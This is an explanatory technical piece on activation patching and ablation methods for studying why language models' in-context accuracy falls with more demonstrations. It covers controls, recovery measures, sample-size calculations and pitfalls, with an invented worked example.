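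Random heads are an essential comparison, but they are sometimes too weak a control. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that setting a chosen group of heads to zero lowered accuracy from 65.6 percent to zero. Doing the same to random heads lowered it to 37.5 percent, so a large part of the damage wasn't specific to the chosen heads. The paper also uses a stricter control, made up of heads selected by how strongly replacing their outputs with random activations affects the model. Removing those heads lowered accuracy to 12.5 or 28.1 percent, depending on the measure used to rank them. (All these scores are multiples of 1/32, so the test may have had as few as 32 problems.) In a study of why accuracy declines as examples accumulate, the comparison heads should come from the same layers as the suspected heads, and patching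 them should disturb the activations about as much.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model gets 80 percent of questions right at 16 shots and 70 percent at 128. A researcher suspects a group of heads and patches their outputs in both directions:

| | Rest of the model runs on the 16-shot prompt | Rest of the model runs on the 128-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads' outputs from the 16-shot run | 80 | 77 |
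| Chosen heads' outputs from the 128-shot run | 74 | 70 |

When the researcher patches random heads from the 16-shot run into the 128-shot run, accuracy rises from 70 to 70.5 percent.

The fall from 80 to 70 shows that the longer prompt is worse, but it doesn't show whether length or content is responsible, or anything about the heads.

The rise from 70 to 77 shows that the chosen heads' 16-shot outputs are enough to recover most of the loss. The usual measure is

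$$R = \frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{128}}{A_{16} - A_{128}} = \frac{77-70}{80-70} = 0.70$$

or 70 percent of the loss. It would be wrong to conclude that the problem starts in these heads. They may be fine themselves and receive bad input from earlier layers, in which case patching their outputs simply bypasses the fault. They may also carry the finished answer, since both runs end in the same question. To check this, the researcher can patch in outputs from a 16-shot prompt with a *different* question, as Wessel did with different tokens. If accuracy still rises to about 77 percent, the heads must carry something more general than the answer.

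Intervening on random heads improves the score by only half a point, so disturbing the model in general explains very little of the gain. Intervening on the chosen heads improves it by 6.5 points more. But a single random group could have an unusually small effect, so the researcher should try many. If the chosen group were no different from a random one, it would beat all of 99 random groups by luck only 1 time in 100.

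The fall from 80 to 74 shows that the heads' 128-shot outputs lower accuracy even when the rest of the model runs on the good prompt. This rules out the possibility that the first patch merely compensated for a fault elsewhere. If the reverse patch had lowered accuracy only to 79.5, patching the heads would still be a way to repair the decline, but the heads probably would not be its cause.

The 70 percent from one patch and the 60 percent from the other are estimates of the same effect under different conditions, so they shouldn't be added together. The patched component accounts for 7 points when the rest of the model is on the long prompt and 6 points when it is on the short one, an average of 6.5. By the same reasoning, the rest of the model accounts for 3 or 4 points, an average of 3.5, and the two averages add up to the full 10 points.

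The same net gain in accuracy can also come from very different numbers of changed answers. Out of 1,000 questions, a patch that corrects 70 answers and breaks none raises accuracy by 7 points, and so does one that corrects 170 and breaks 100. The second patch looks less like a repair and more like a change in how the model answers, so a study should report how many answers were corrected and how many were broken.

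*In-Context Fixation* shows how misleading high recovery can be. In Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, the probability of the right label was 0.443 after demonstrations with balanced labels and 0.048 when every demonstration had the wrong label. Patching in the attention outputs of three layers from the balanced prompt raised the lower probability to 0.431, almost complete recovery. But those layers ranked second among all 560 possible groups of three, and the average group recovered only 18 percent.

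Patching four of the model's 128 heads recovered 87.6 percent of the gap, and patching eight recovered 129.8 percent. The patched outputs evidently push toward the right label harder in combination than they do in the balanced run. Since heads can't cause more than 100 percent of a loss, $R$ measures what a patch can achieve and is only a rough measure of how much of the harm the heads cause.

Setting heads to zero did not reduce the errors, and Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient for the right answer but not necessary for the failure. However, the zeroing and patching experiments used different sets of heads. Liu chose which heads to zero by their direct contribution to the logits, and only one of the two zeroed heads named in the paper is among the four in the patching result. Patching those same four heads in reverse, from the one-sided prompt into the balanced one, would be a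 much better test.

### How many questions it takes

The effects in the invented example are large. Real effects may be closer to 2.5 points, and most studies of model internals are too small to detect that reliably.

A study should ask the same questions in both conditions, because then only the answers that change matter. If a share $p_d$ of the answers change and accuracy falls by $d$, the number of questions for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect) is approximately

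$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{p_d} + 0.84\sqrt{p_d - d^2}\,\big)^2}{d^2}$$

With $p_d = 0.10$ and $d = 0.025$, this gives about 1,250 answers. About 125 of them change, 78 from right to wrong and 47 from wrong to right. The test, known as McNemar's test, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 78 to 47.

If the researcher used different questions in the two conditions, detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 77.5 percent would take about 4,200 questions in each. Using the same questions in both requires far fewer, but the number rises as more answers change between conditions. If 20 percent of answers change instead of 10, it doubles from about 1,250 to about 2,500. Answers with long reasoning probably change more often than one-word labels, so mathematics needs especially large tests.

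By the same formula, if 10 percent of answers changed, a test on Ovcharov's 204 news texts would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about 6 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 2.5 points, which is too small a fall for a test of this size to detect reliably.

The 1,250 questions should also be paired with many different sets of demonstrations. If they all follow the same 128 examples, a significant result shows only that this particular prompt is worse, which may be due to one odd example. A researcher who tests many groups of heads or many tasks will also find some "significant" effects by chance. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* combines McNemar's test with a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher searching through heads should also apply a correction, or else run the final test on a fresh set of questions.

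### Prompts that don't line up

Patching is simplest when the two prompts match token for token. Gao and Gao built most of their prompt pairs this way, changing only one sentence or label. A 16-shot and a 128-shot prompt can't match like that because 112 demonstrations in the longer prompt have no counterpart in the shorter one.

If the new demonstrations go in front, both prompts still end with the same 16 demonstrations and test question, so the researcher can count positions from the end and patch head outputs at matching positions. Starting with the last position alone is usually best. As *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* explains, disabling a head at every position also cuts off the information it passes to later heads, so a head that only supplies information to an induction head can be mistaken for an induction head.

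Keys are harder to copy between prompts than outputs, because most current models mark position by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. If each demonstration has 25 tokens, the question starts at token 401 in the shorter prompt and token 3,201 in the longer one. A key copied after the rotation would keep its old position, so the model would compute attention as if that token were 2,800 tokens from its actual place. The researcher has to copy the key before the rotation and let the model rotate it for the new position. The researcher can't copy an attention pattern at all, because 400 weights don't fit a prompt of 3,200 tokens, but can copy a summary such as the question's total share of attention.

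Another solution is to put neutral text in front of the 16-shot prompt until it is as long as the 128-shot prompt. If accuracy stays at 80 percent, the padded prompt can supply activations for patching that come from an accurate run and match the 128-shot prompt in position. Patching isn't needed yet if accuracy falls to 70 percent, because length alone has reproduced the decline.

### Activations the model would never produce

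A patched run combines activations from two prompts, and the combination may be one that no real prompt would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such combinations are common across many intervention methods. Sometimes they are harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. In other cases, the patch produces the right answer by activating a route that the model never normally uses.

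To test whether researchers could detect such cases, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts and became active only when an intervention pushed the model outside its usual range. Liu and Chen therefore knew exactly which successful patches depended on the planted pathways.

Measuring how far the patched activation is from normal ones did not identify the false successes. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", a distance measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking them out, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the point of the patch, the false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the real successes were.

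A better check is to examine the neurons that come after the patch. Liu and Chen limited every later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This check scored 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. In the invented example, the researcher could apply the same limits to the patched 128-shot run. If accuracy fell from 77 back to 70, the recovery would be suspect.

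How often this happens without planted pathways seems to depend on the model and the method. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30 percent in Qwen2.5-7B for an optimized search that had to avoid the model's real mechanism for subject-verb agreement. Copying whole head outputs from a real run is therefore probably safer than searching for a direction that produces the right answer, and much safer than multiplying a vector by 25.

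Ablation has a similar problem, because the result depends on what replaces the missing output. Gao and Gao kept only 67 named heads at the last position and replaced the outputs of the others with their averages. When the averages came from ordinary text, keeping the named heads did no better than keeping random heads or none. When the averages came from matching prompts, a larger set of 79 heads preserved about 60 percent of the model's preference for the right label and clearly beat random heads.

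*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) recommends replacing a component's output with its average over prompts that have the same structure and token positions. In a study of decline, the averages for the 128-shot run therefore have to come from other 128-shot prompts. If they came from 16-shot prompts, where performance peaks, the ablation would also insert outputs from the better-performing run, and those outputs could cause the recovery.

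*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure can also change which components look important, so it is best to choose the measure in advance. Accuracy should be the final test, since that is what declined.

### Backups, brakes and crowds of heads

When a patch damages one head, others may partly compensate, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In the example, the reverse patch lowered accuracy to 74, but later heads might have offset some of the damage. To check, the researcher can find the heads that support the right answer more after the patch than before it, freeze them at their outputs from before the patch, and patch again. If accuracy now falls to 72, compensation had offset 2 points of the damage.

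A head's effect may also depend on the state of other heads, and patching one at a time can't reveal this. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* proposes measuring the effect of a head $B$ twice, once with an earlier head $A$ in its normal state and once with $A$ patched to $A'$. With $y$ for the logit difference between two answers and $B'$ for the patched state of $B$, the change in $B$'s effect is

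$$\big[y(A',B') - y(A',B)\big] - \big[y(A,B') - y(A,B)\big]$$

If this is zero, the effect of $B$ carries over. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something in a sentence, the median change was 2.6 percent of the effect's typical size. That is encouraging, but the two prompts in that test differ much less than a 16-shot and a 128-shot prompt. In the invented example, $B$ is the chosen heads and $A$ is the rest of the model. The heads' effect changes from 6 points to 7, which is a small interaction.

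Some heads lower the score for the right answer on average and are still useful. Gao and Gao found 24 heads in Qwen3-4B that suppress the label the model saw most recently. Removing them nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label, raising it by 1.39 nats (units of natural log-probability), compared with 0.22 for random heads. But without them the model favored whichever label came last. A researcher studying why performance declines with more examples could easily blame these heads, although they correct a bias toward the most recent label.

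Effects may also be spread so widely that no single head stands out. In Gao and Gao's experiments, no head in Qwen3-4B directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a preference of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Half of the change between two opposite answers was carried by 14 heads, and 80 percent by 46. Effects were spread even more widely in Llama 3.2 3B, where removing any one of the 288 heads tested changed the preference by at most 0.12 nats. Yet removing the 24 heads ranked as suppressing the preference most, all together and on new prompts, raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

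Accuracy is too coarse a measure to find heads with such small effects one at a time. If 50 heads each cause 0.2 points of a 10-point decline, and patching one changes 2 percent of answers, detecting its effect would take about 39,000 questions. The researcher can instead rank heads by their effect on the logits, where small changes are visible on every question. The researcher can then patch the top-ranked heads together and measure accuracy on new questions.

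### Long answers

The discussion so far assumes a short answer at the end of the prompt. But Qwen3-8B's number theory solutions run to many tokens, and those from the 16-shot and 128-shot runs soon diverge. Once they do, a token in one solution, such as token 50, has no counterpart in the other.

The researcher could give both runs the same partial solution and patch at the next important step. The researcher should then measure the probability of that step, because the average over all tokens can improve while accuracy falls, as it did on MATH. This works if a few steps decide the answer and the researcher knows which they are. It can't show how the model would recover from its own mistakes.

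Patching one step may also restore very little accuracy, even if the same heads cause the drop at every step. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a solution right. If it gets each step right 97.8 percent of the time at 16 shots and 96.5 percent at 128, its overall accuracy falls from 80 percent to 70. Restoring one step to its 16-shot accuracy raises overall 128-shot accuracy only from 70 to 71 percent.

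To repair every step, the researcher can run the two prompts side by side. The 128-shot run generates the solution one token at a time, and the researcher appends each new token to the 16-shot run as well. Before each token, the researcher copies the chosen heads' outputs from the 16-shot run into the 128-shot run. Both runs always contain the same solution so far, so their positions line up when counted from the end. This roughly doubles the computation, and the 16-shot run has to process text that it might never have generated, so its activations may not be entirely normal. The reverse experiment, in which the 16-shot run generates the solution and the heads' outputs come from the 128-shot run, would show whether the same heads can also cause the decline.
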